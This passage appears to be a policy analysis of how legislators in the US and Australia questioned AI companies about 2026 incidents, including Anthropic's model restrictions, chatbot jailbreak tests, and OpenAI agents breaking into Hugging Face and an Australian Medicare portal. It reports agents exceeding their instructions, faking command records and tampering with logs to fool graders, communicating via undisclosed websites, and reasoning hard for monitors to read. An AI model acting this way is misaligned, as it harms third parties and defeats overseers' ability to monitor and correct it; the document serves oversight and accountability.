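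These objections are fair, but none undermines the central finding. One success shows that someone can get round a safeguard, though not how often people would succeed. GAO's Kevin Walsh said the products were "not fully in the control of the companies", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The evidence supports that statement, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous the chatbots make a would-be attacker.

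An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is better for comparing products. ASIS International reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Perplexity did so every time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Companies can greatly affect what a casual user obtains, even if a persistent investigator can defeat every company's safeguards. Lawmakers who hear that no safeguard is perfect could ask why some are much worse than others.

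A lawmaker could easily check the companies' reply that GAO tested older models by asking each company to let GAO repeat its test on the current model, with the prompts kept secret. The lawmaker could also ask what happened after the products suspended GAO's accounts. If a person reviewed the conversations, the company should be able to say when, and whether it considered contacting the police. If nobody reviewed them, a real attacker might also have continued unnoticed.

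### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to limit its hacking ability. In June 2026 Amazon reported a possible way around those safeguards, and its report apparently led the government to act against the supplier.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions entirely.

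The government had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small group of partners because of its hacking ability, so a bypass of Fable's safeguards might have given the public an ability the company thought too dangerous to release. But Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's finding was, and the government gave no official explanation at the time. The department's critics also had reason to be suspicious, because the administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute over military uses of Claude.

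Four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June. According to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, they asked what risk the department had seen, what analysis it had done beforehand, whether Anthropic's models differed from other AI tools, and "what principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing between models. They gave the department until the end of the following week to reply.

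The questions were good because they did not assume that the restrictions were wrong. If the department had analysed the risk, it could describe the analysis, in a classified reply if necessary. The request for a comparison was especially useful. In later tests, GAO investigators got round the safeguards of all four leading chatbots, so a bypass alone can't explain why the government restricted only one company's models.

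### What the senators asked in August

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, sent a longer letter to six senior officials. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI developer had roughly doubled after the order of 12 June. The rise shows at most what investors expected, and the number of customers who switched would be better evidence.

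*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the press release Senator Warner's office issued for the letter, was harsher and called the government's responses "haphazard". In the letter itself, the senators also said that the government could not be passive, and cited OpenAI's attack in July. This is consistent with their criticism of the June order, because they objected to how the government had made its decision and wanted Congress to pass a law setting out the process.

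The senators made nine requests and allowed 30 days for a response. Most importantly, they asked how the administration would distinguish between an isolated bypass, a flaw a company could fix, and an ability too dangerous to release. With a clear answer, companies would know when to expect a warning and when to expect an immediate order. The senators also asked how a company could present its own technical evidence and appeal.

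The senators also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they informally pressed a company to change a model and suggested that it might be penalized if it refused. The concern was realistic, since Duncan reports that officials had recently considered restricting Mythos because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access, and held off when Anthropic withdrew it. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. An informal arrangement may be quicker and less disruptive than a formal order, but it leaves little for Congress or a court to review.

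In their letter, the senators sent the same nine requests to six officials without saying who should answer which, so each could wait for the others. They would have done better to ask the Commerce Department for the record of its June decision and the White House for its policy on future cases. They could also have asked when Commerce received Amazon's report, whether the department gave Anthropic a chance to respond before the order, and what had changed by 30 June. Without those facts, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or the government reversed a mistake.

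### Letters to the White House task force

In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds took a broader approach, urging Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on advanced AI, to develop a national strategy for AI safety and cyberdefence. In their letter of 18 November, they asked him for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and for security standards for agents, and argued that the country could not rely on individual companies to solve the problem.

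The senators cited the flaws in the programming language PHP, the disruption to banking by rogue AI, and data breaches at Japanese companies. They also cited a report from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, that the Chinese model Qwen had tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during testing. Cohere competes with Qwen's maker, so the government should try to reproduce the result before relying on it.

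These incidents do not all need the same remedy. PHP's maintainers should fix a flaw in it quickly, whereas an agent that connects to an unauthorised server needs tighter limits on its network access. The senators were also writing during a series of ordinary technical failures, including a software problem at a large bank. The day before their letter, the country's top homeland security official had blamed the recent outages on ageing computer systems rather than cyberattacks. The senators may still have been right about the banking incident they cited, but lawmakers should confirm the cause of an outage before using it as evidence about AI.

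Clayton could answer both letters with a strategy document and reveal little about what the government had done. The senators could instead ask, for each incident, which agency first learned of it, whom it warned, and how long the warning took. The answers would show whether information from companies like Anthropic is reaching the people who need it.

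## Judging the company's answer

Anthropic replied to the House members on 24 August, the day answers were due, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. On 2 September Rep. Greg Casar told both companies that their responses were insufficient, although his office acknowledged that each had supplied some information. That judgment covers each response as a whole, but to follow up effectively, a lawmaker needs to know which questions the company answered and whether its answers are true.

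### Scoring a reply

Staff can start by giving every question its own row, splitting up any that ask for several things, and copying the company's exact words beside it. Each row then gets one of four marks:

- Answered: the company supplied the fact or document requested, for the whole period in question.
- Partly answered: it supplied some of this, or answered an easier version of the question.
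- Referred to another document: it pointed to something published elsewhere.
- Ignored: it supplied nothing.

An open refusal belongs under "ignored", but staff should write down any reason the company gives, because a lawmaker can dispute it or offer terms that address it.

"Referred to another document" should only be a temporary mark. Someone has to check the document for the answer and update the mark. Companies can reasonably refer to a published report that contains the answer, but they should give the page number. In its reply, OpenAI pointed the House members to a conference presentation, a blog post, the 91-page METR and Redwood report, and reports by Hugging Face and by JFrog, which makes the package software the agents exploited.

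OpenAI took the same approach in September. When reporters asked about the letters from Hawley and Van Hollen, a spokesperson replied that the company had already published a detailed report, according to Scripps News. The report covers some of what Hawley asked, but it can't meet Van Hollen's request that OpenAI give federal agencies access to information.

The last step is to check each answer against evidence the company does not control. For example, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access that day, and the investigators' transcripts are consistent with this, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also said that a model first gained administrator access to its package service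 on 26 June, but the investigators had no remit to check this. Both dates may be right, but a lawmaker should treat only 13 July as confirmed.

### What the August replies left out

The table applies the four marks to Casar's descriptions of the two replies, so it reflects his assessment. For some questions, he wrote only that Anthropic had failed to "fully answer" them, which could mean it answered them partly or not at all.

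| Company | What the House members asked | Mark, going by Casar's account | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How often its models reached the internet without authorisation | Partly answered: a footnote mentions activity in May and June but gives no count | Records of the websites the agents used |
| OpenAI | Whether monitoring was disconnected during earlier tests | Ignored | OpenAI's October statement that several deployments had started without monitoring |
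| OpenAI | How it classified the models under its Preparedness Framework | Ignored | Dated internal records |
| OpenAI | Whether it told law enforcement or any government agency | Ignored: the reply names none | The agencies themselves |
| OpenAI | The task prompts and scoring incentives | Referred to other documents, which describe them but do not reproduce them | METR and Redwood, who read the transcripts |
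| OpenAI | What happened to the credentials and data its models took | Ignored | The victims' records, in part |
| Anthropic | How often an internally deployed model acted outside its boundary | Ignored | Internal records |
| Anthropic | What the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones | Not fully answered | The fourth incident, disclosed in September |
| Anthropic | Whether anyone noticed odd network traffic before 23 July | Ignored | Network logs, if anyone kept them |
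| Anthropic | When staff must report incidents to managers, victims and the government | Not fully answered | The written rules |
| Both | Whether they would guarantee no repeat, and keep pursuing self-improving AI until they could | Ignored | None for a guarantee |

By this account, the companies were most open about events they had already described in public, and much less open about what else their models had done and how managers had prepared for it. They may have been cautious for legal reasons, since an admission about an earlier incident might help someone sue. Some of these questions would also take far longer than two weeks to answer. A company could still say when it will answer them, and lawmakers should give it more credit for that than for silence.

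Casar's letters would be more useful if they followed the numbering of the original questions. He gave OpenAI nine groups of unanswered points without saying which of the 23 questions he considered settled. He told Anthropic that it had failed to fully answer a majority of its 17 questions, which could mean anywhere from nine to all 17. A published list of his judgments on each question would have left the companies less room to argue about what they still had to answer. To its credit, Casar's office published both replies, so anyone can check his verdict.

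Casar was more specific about Anthropic's experiments. In its reply, the company said that it had run follow-up tests of what its models believed during the incidents, but said little about the results. Casar asked for a full report with the results, a complete timeline and METR's findings, and asked when Anthropic would publish it.

### A promise in OpenAI's reply

According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its engineers were developing a way to shut AI systems down automatically. The company also said it would monitor its models' actions more closely and had made it harder for them to reach the internet during safety tests. OpenAI described only the last measure as complete. Staff should record whether each measure is planned, in use or tested, because a reply that mixes the three can make a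 company seem better protected than it is.

The shutdown plan was not new either. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already described the work in its August report. For now, an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity themselves if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

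This rule is more useful to a lawmaker than the promise of automation because it is precise enough to test. Under it, the staff on call should have paused the evaluation after the 27 June alert, because that alert was genuine. A lawmaker could ask how many alerts have come in since the rule took effect, how many led to a pause, and how long each pause took.

### What arrived by 15 September

Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer the remaining questions. It is unclear whether either replied to him by then, but some of the missing information came out in other ways.

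By 10 September, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites to communicate, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had referred to the May and June activity in a footnote but had not described it. The footnote left out something substantial, though the reporting does not show that OpenAI lied in its reply. On 16 September, the day after Casar's deadline, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents.

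In September, Anthropic published the results of its experiments and disclosed the fourth incident, which showed that the first three were not the only ones. It had found the fourth incident in August. If it already knew about the incident when it replied to the House members on August 24, it withheld a fact they had directly asked about; otherwise, its reply was merely incomplete. Anthropic should be able to say which day it found the incident.

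Staff should add information like this to the score sheet, with its source, even when it arrives outside the correspondence. A company that volunteers an answer late has behaved better than one that confirms it after a journalist has found out, but the two will look the same if the sheet records only the final answers.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to investigate

An independent investigation can be much better than a company's assurance, but only on the questions the investigators were free to examine. OpenAI agreed on seven questions with METR and Redwood: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

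None of the seven covers decisions by OpenAI's managers. The parties also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. As a result, the investigators could not say why the tests resumed after the 5 July response. Their report deals directly with only one of Casar's nine groups of unanswered points, the one about prompts and scoring incentives.

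OpenAI told the agents to break into each target through one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But the benchmark's creators estimate that around 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. Many agents therefore had an impossible task, which drove them to look for ways to cheat. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it is a problem the company can fix.

Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm its contents. OpenAI's reply cites both documents, so a reader could easily assume that one verifies the other. The two documents agree on much of the story, but events that only OpenAI has described remain unconfirmed.

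According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. In its July update, OpenAI said CrowdStrike's work included checking what the models had done inside OpenAI's own network, which METR and Redwood did not examine. A lawmaker could ask to see CrowdStrike's written conclusions, and should ask which findings it validated and which it did not test.

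### Which dates and how many days

Accounts of the period that METR and Redwood covered differ because some give the formal scope and others give the dates most of the evidence comes from. OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, the dates Casar gave, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, may have added to the confusion by describing those dates as the scope in a summary published under the report's title.

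The investigators' copy of the message board ran to 19 July, but they ended their graphs at 13 July because later activity was out of scope. They therefore had at least some of the evidence from the board's last six days, which the agreement excluded from their analysis.

OpenAI planned two days of access, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It then invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. Casar gave the correct total, but the extra visits changed what the investigators could conclude.

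They began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. To check how complete this set was, they took messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

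The company then gave the investigators a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to a specific action and probably identified the writer of six more. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully faked the records of some commands. An investigation that ended after the planned two days would have missed this. A lawmaker who receives an outside report should therefore ask how long the investigators spent on site and how they tested whether they had all the data.

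### How far to trust the findings

The final set of transcripts was nearly complete for one week, but it was too long for the three investigators to read. They relied on agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and summarise the findings. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed many errors in the summaries and could not rule out that the model had misled them. In one case, an analysis agent described a malicious change submitted to Hugging Face's private code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

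The investigators could not have covered so much material in six days without this help. Their main counts are fairly reliable, because they had the actual messages and could check the numbers in several ways. Their account of why the agents acted as they did deserves more caution.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 excerpts, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether the cuts mattered.

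METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators admitted they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Their candour is a reason to trust them, but investigators will face this pressure whenever a company can choose whether to let them in.

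Lawmakers can also misread a good report. Casar told OpenAI that agents had tried to alter logs "to avoid detection". The investigators found that the agents were trying to fool the program they thought would grade them, and only rarely and weakly reasoned about hiding from people. Agents that tamper with their own records are alarming in either case, but OpenAI could use the difference to dispute Casar's whole statement.

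### OpenAI's reasons for limiting access

OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and 13 July as the end because the attack on Hugging Face finished then. These dates make sense for a study of the attack, but less sense for a study of OpenAI's failure to prevent it, because they leave out the warning signs of May.

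OpenAI also cited time. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader request for data but said they could proceed without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer. Twelve days later it supplied the larger set of transcripts. The delay was probably genuine, and the episode suggests that when a company says it doesn't have time, lawmakers should ask how much it needs.

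The investigators could not test the prototype behind about 95% of the attack activity. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Switching off a model that had broken into another company was sensible, but that doesn't explain why outsiders could never test a copy later in a secure, isolated system. Anthropic learned a good deal about its own incidents by running Mythos 5 again.

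According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation could take weeks or months and would require researchers to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff. At OpenAI, METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers but could not run the main model. METR had also said that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts quickly, which fairly describes what it achieved in August. OpenAI can cite the result as a good answer about how its agents behaved that week, but most of the House members' other questions should still be marked "ignored".

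### The contract Anthropic changed

The clearest example of a company changing its conduct after a lawmaker's letter came before the summer's incidents. Gottheimer objected to Project Glasswing's non-disclosure agreement because it stopped participants from sharing the flaws they found. In the letter, published by his office, he gave the example of a large hospital that could not warn smaller ones using similar software. By 18 May, Anthropic had announced exceptions.

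Gottheimer asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement so that participants could share their findings with trusted partners in their industries. Anthropic announced that they could share information about urgent threats with trusted partners and others affected. By the standard used for the August replies, Anthropic granted the request in part. Gottheimer's office claimed in a subheading of its press release that Anthropic had removed the restrictions, but further down it called the changes "carve-outs". The agreement might still restrict sharing findings that are serious but not urgent, and checking this would require the revised text.

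It is also unclear how much the letter contributed to the change. The timing is consistent with the letter having prompted it, but the account comes from Gottheimer's own office. Participants may already have complained, since a company that finds a flaw in widely used software will often need to tell its suppliers. Gottheimer also sent copies to the Treasury Secretary, the heads of several intelligence and security agencies, and the chief executives of four other technology companies, any of whom could have raised the matter separately.

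The best evidence would be a dated draft of the exceptions. If Anthropic began writing them only after the letter arrived, and its staff discussed the letter while writing, Gottheimer deserves much of the credit. If a draft already existed, he may have sped it up or had no effect. It would also help to know how Anthropic explained the change to participants, who had no reason to flatter a member of Congress.

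Gottheimer's letter also asked OpenAI to allow the same kind of sharing in its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, so the two companies' responses can be compared. If that programme had similar restrictions and OpenAI kept them, the letter was evidently not enough by itself to get a company to change its terms. If both companies loosened their terms within weeks, it is more likely that the letter influenced them, though customers could have pressed both at once.

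### Why that request worked and the demand for logs didn't

Gottheimer wanted a change to one part of one contract. Anthropic could make it without revealing anything about its models or admitting a mistake, and the change served Glasswing's purpose of getting flaws fixed. About 40 companies had signed the agreement, so any of them could tell whether the terms had changed. He also opened by praising the project, which made it easy for Anthropic to agree.

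The demand for logs had none of these advantages. It was vague, and publishing the logs carried risks for the victims as well as the companies. Even if OpenAI had released thousands of pages, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood needed three visits to determine this for a single week. The companies also had more to lose, because the logs might have contained evidence of negligence.

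Lawmakers still have reason to make demands that companies may refuse, because a member who asked only for what companies would readily give would have little influence over anything important. The demand for logs addressed a more serious problem than the Glasswing letter did, and the companies' refusal to publish them is useful evidence for anyone arguing that Congress should compel disclosure. But a lawmaker who can't compel anything will usually learn more by breaking a large demand into pieces and starting with one that the company would find embarrassing to refuse.

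The task prompt is a good candidate for publication. Casar complained that both August reports describe what OpenAI told its agents without reproducing it. A prompt is shorter than a transcript and should contain none of the victims' data, and OpenAI could black out any detail that would help someone exploit an unpatched flaw. METR and Redwood have read the agents' transcripts, so they could confirm that the published version was the one OpenAI used.

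## Calling executives to testify

At a hearing, lawmakers can follow up at once, in public, if an executive doesn't answer a question. If a company skips a question in a written reply, they may wait weeks for another chance to ask it. But a hearing's usefulness depends on who testifies, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman stayed away from hearings in both Washington and Canberra.

### From private meetings to an investigation

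Altman met senators privately in late July, soon after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Private meetings usually leave no transcript to compare with the company's reports.

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to "immediately schedule open hearings". Casar and his colleagues wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify. One of the 19, Delia Ramirez, had joined her subcommittee's Republican chairman ten days earlier in asking OpenAI for a briefing. As members of the minority, the Democrats needed Johnson or a Republican chair to agree to hearings.

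The lawmakers who asked for executives to testify also raised the threat of mass unemployment from AI. That gave a committee chair who worried about the break-ins but not about jobs less reason to agree. A witness questioned on both subjects can also spend most of the time on the easier one.

Josh Hawley already chaired a subcommittee, so he could start an investigation on his own. In his letter of 9 September he told Altman that he was investigating because of "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He demanded answers to his questions, as well as records on OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. His subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which is an unusual remit for an AI investigation. OpenAI could argue in court that its internal decisions about testing were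 a matter for another committee, although an attack by AI agents on a power grid would be a disaster.

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) predicted that OpenAI probably wouldn't comply, because it had answered the House members late and only in part. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The House members also had no power to compel a reply, so OpenAI's response to them is an imperfect guide to how it would respond to a committee chair.

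It is unclear what OpenAI gave Hawley by his deadline of 1 October, or whether a subpoena followed. A committee can receive documents in confidence, so OpenAI may have sent some without an announcement. Hawley would probably have needed a vote or the consent of Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, to issue a subpoena. Kim was also worried about unreported incidents, so he may well have agreed. Hawley loses the chair in January, and his investigation will lapse unless a Democrat takes it over.

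### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee called its hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Altman may have had a legal reason to decline the invitation to testify. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI the day before, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computer systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Altman's sworn testimony could have become evidence in a case like this, although he may have declined before the group sued.

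Of the five witnesses who did appear, Chris Painter of METR knew the most about the attack, because his colleagues had read the agents' transcripts. He told the senators that the attack was "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal, which was to cheat on the test without getting caught. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but agents with the same goal would probably have looked for another target.

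Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that researchers already see models "scheming", by which he meant knowingly deceiving people while pursuing some other goal. He recommended independent tests throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning in a form people can inspect.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable way to monitor such a model, and he considered training other models to translate for it "a very brittle solution".

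The answer to Gallego's short, factual question supports Blumenthal's concern that OpenAI's newer model Astra is harder to monitor. Altman's absence limited what the subcommittee could learn. Hobbhahn could describe what researchers had seen in one model, but only OpenAI could say how often its current models reason this way and whether it would delay a release because of it.

Hobbhahn also thought that leading developers could fully automate AI research within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that companies might put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision. These forecasts may be right, but they are much less certain than Painter's evidence and do little to explain what went wrong in July. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he could not take the place of a current employee.

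Hawley favoured a simple rule for damage, "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that victims might already be able to sue under state negligence and product-liability law, and that laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. Criminal law is harder to use because prosecutors traditionally have to prove that a person intended the crime.

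Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if nobody can prove it was careless. As far as anyone knows, the July attack caused none of these harms, so Hugging Face would probably still have to rely on the older laws. Hawley's rule would cover far more incidents than Ohm's.

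Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed a human attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". He added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

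His example was useful because it showed that a simple precaution can work. But the Monterrey attack was deliberately carried out by a person, while in July the agents exceeded their instructions on their own. Stronger passwords help against both, but asking OpenAI to supervise its tests more closely would not protect a utility from a criminal.

The senators disagreed most about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed that China would not pause. Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy.

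Gallego had a point, although a government can control AI strictly at home and still race to build it. The dispute has little to do with the failure in July, because OpenAI could have stopped one evaluation for a few days after the 27 June alert without giving China a meaningful lead. A senator who worries about China can support a rule on when to stop a test and still oppose a general pause.

### What only OpenAI could answer

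Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and carried on. None of the witnesses could confirm or rebut it because, as MeriTalk pointed out, METR had not established when OpenAI learned of the behaviour.

The table suggests witnesses the subcommittee could have called to answer the main open questions. Altman is the best witness for only one question.

| Open question | Best witness from OpenAI |
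|---|---|
| Why did staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June? | The manager responsible for the on-call staff |
| What did the people who restarted the tests in July know, and did anyone object? | The executive who approved the restart |
| How had OpenAI classified the prototype before the test began? | A member of its Safety Advisory Group |
| What did OpenAI remove from the outside investigators' report, and why? | The person who approved the redactions |
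| When did OpenAI's leaders and board learn of each warning? | Altman |

### An agent in Australia's Medicare statistics

Australian lawmakers faced a similar problem but had less power over the company. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then turned to a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance system.

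Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

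| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after searching old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
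| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the access and another four to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to tell its leaders and AI experts. Agency staff had at first rated the impact as low, which may explain part of that delay. Lawmakers were right to direct most of their anger at OpenAI, but requiring companies to report faster will achieve less if agencies are slow to pass the reports to the right people.

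### Two inquiries, one witness

One of the two parliamentary inquiries looking into AI at the time was a Senate inquiry led by the Greens, a minor party. It was mainly examining how AI and data centres affect communities, water and energy. It asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear in Canberra on 1 October, but neither went. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies blamed short notice, because the invitations had arrived only late the week before, and that Anthropic asked for another date.

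OpenAI instead sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which met in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says that Altman declined to appear there. But according to Stan, the joint committee never asked him to appear, so the newspaper may have confused the two inquiries.

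Short notice was a reasonable excuse, since the Senate inquiry gave the executives about a week to arrange a trip across the Pacific. But Kwon was in Sydney five days after the Canberra hearing. The senators could have tested the excuse by offering several dates over the following month, since a company that turns down all of them can no longer cite scheduling as the reason.

### What the committee could compel

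The Australian Senate can order people to attend and produce documents, and can punish refusal as contempt, but the Parliament of Australia describes these powers as seldom used. A joint committee has only the powers the two Houses delegate to it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Powers of committees*. When the Houses' procedures differ, it follows the Senate's. The Senate's established practice is to invite witnesses and summon them only when circumstances warrant it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 30*.

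So the joint committee could probably have summoned someone in Australia, depending on the terms Parliament had set for it. These rules don't settle whether a summons binds a person abroad, and enforcing one against an executive who stayed in California would have been difficult anyway. OpenAI has a team in Australia, so a more practical option was to summon local staff and demand the documents they held.

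OpenAI had commercial reasons to testify without a summons. It had told the committee that Australia would need to change its copyright law to attract data centres and AI model training, and it had good reason to be polite to the parliament it wanted to make that change. The government was also considering new regulation, which would affect OpenAI whether or not it sent a witness.

Executives who testify do not always answer the questions, however. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that an earlier Senate committee on AI heard from several large technology companies and complained in its final report of their "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions".

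### What Kwon told the committee

Kwon began by apologizing and said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it is better to give a warning even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the access might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

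His explanation accounts for some of the four weeks between the discovery and the email. It doesn't explain why, after all that preparation, OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public when it had other contacts. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Altman had met Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident weeks earlier. An obvious question for Altman is whether he knew about it when he met Marles.

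The committee did get some useful facts. Kwon said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, and that it would welcome a law requiring companies to report incidents. He also said that a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now went to alignment. The figure is vague, and alignment is only part of safety research, but five US senators got less in 2024 when they asked about OpenAI's pledge on computing power. The figure also gives lawmakers a specific claim to ask about in future.

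Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified by video link that the company had looked for similar access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would report any such case "within a matter of days, or sooner". Its conduct in July supports that timeline, since it notified the organisations affected by its test incidents about three days after identifying them. Members could have asked whether it gave notice as quickly after finding the fourth incident in August.

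### From the hearing to the final report

Six days after Kwon testified, the committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. They recommended independent safety audits by experts with access to the companies' systems, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). On 10 November the government announced that it would make independent evaluation and incident reporting mandatory for the leading AI companies, under a new regulator.

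The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, says the committee wants evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. The committee also wants to stop regulators from imposing penalties based on companies' mandatory incident reports, although regulators could still investigate independently. Senators and members also called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, which would retain knowledge of the subject between inquiries.

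This was quick by the standards of Congress, but the hearing was only part of the reason. The government had already planned national standards for AI and ordered its own rapid review of the Medicare incident. A government with a majority in the lower house can also adopt a committee's advice much faster than a US president and a divided Congress can agree on a bill. None of the recommendations is law yet. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the June access, and Australian police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

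### Choosing the witnesses

The chief executive is the right witness when lawmakers want to know what the company's leaders knew, or want the company to commit to a change. The engineer who handled the alert of 27 June, for example, could not promise that OpenAI would stop the next test. Security managers and engineers are better witnesses to what happened, since Altman could truthfully say that he did not handle the alert.

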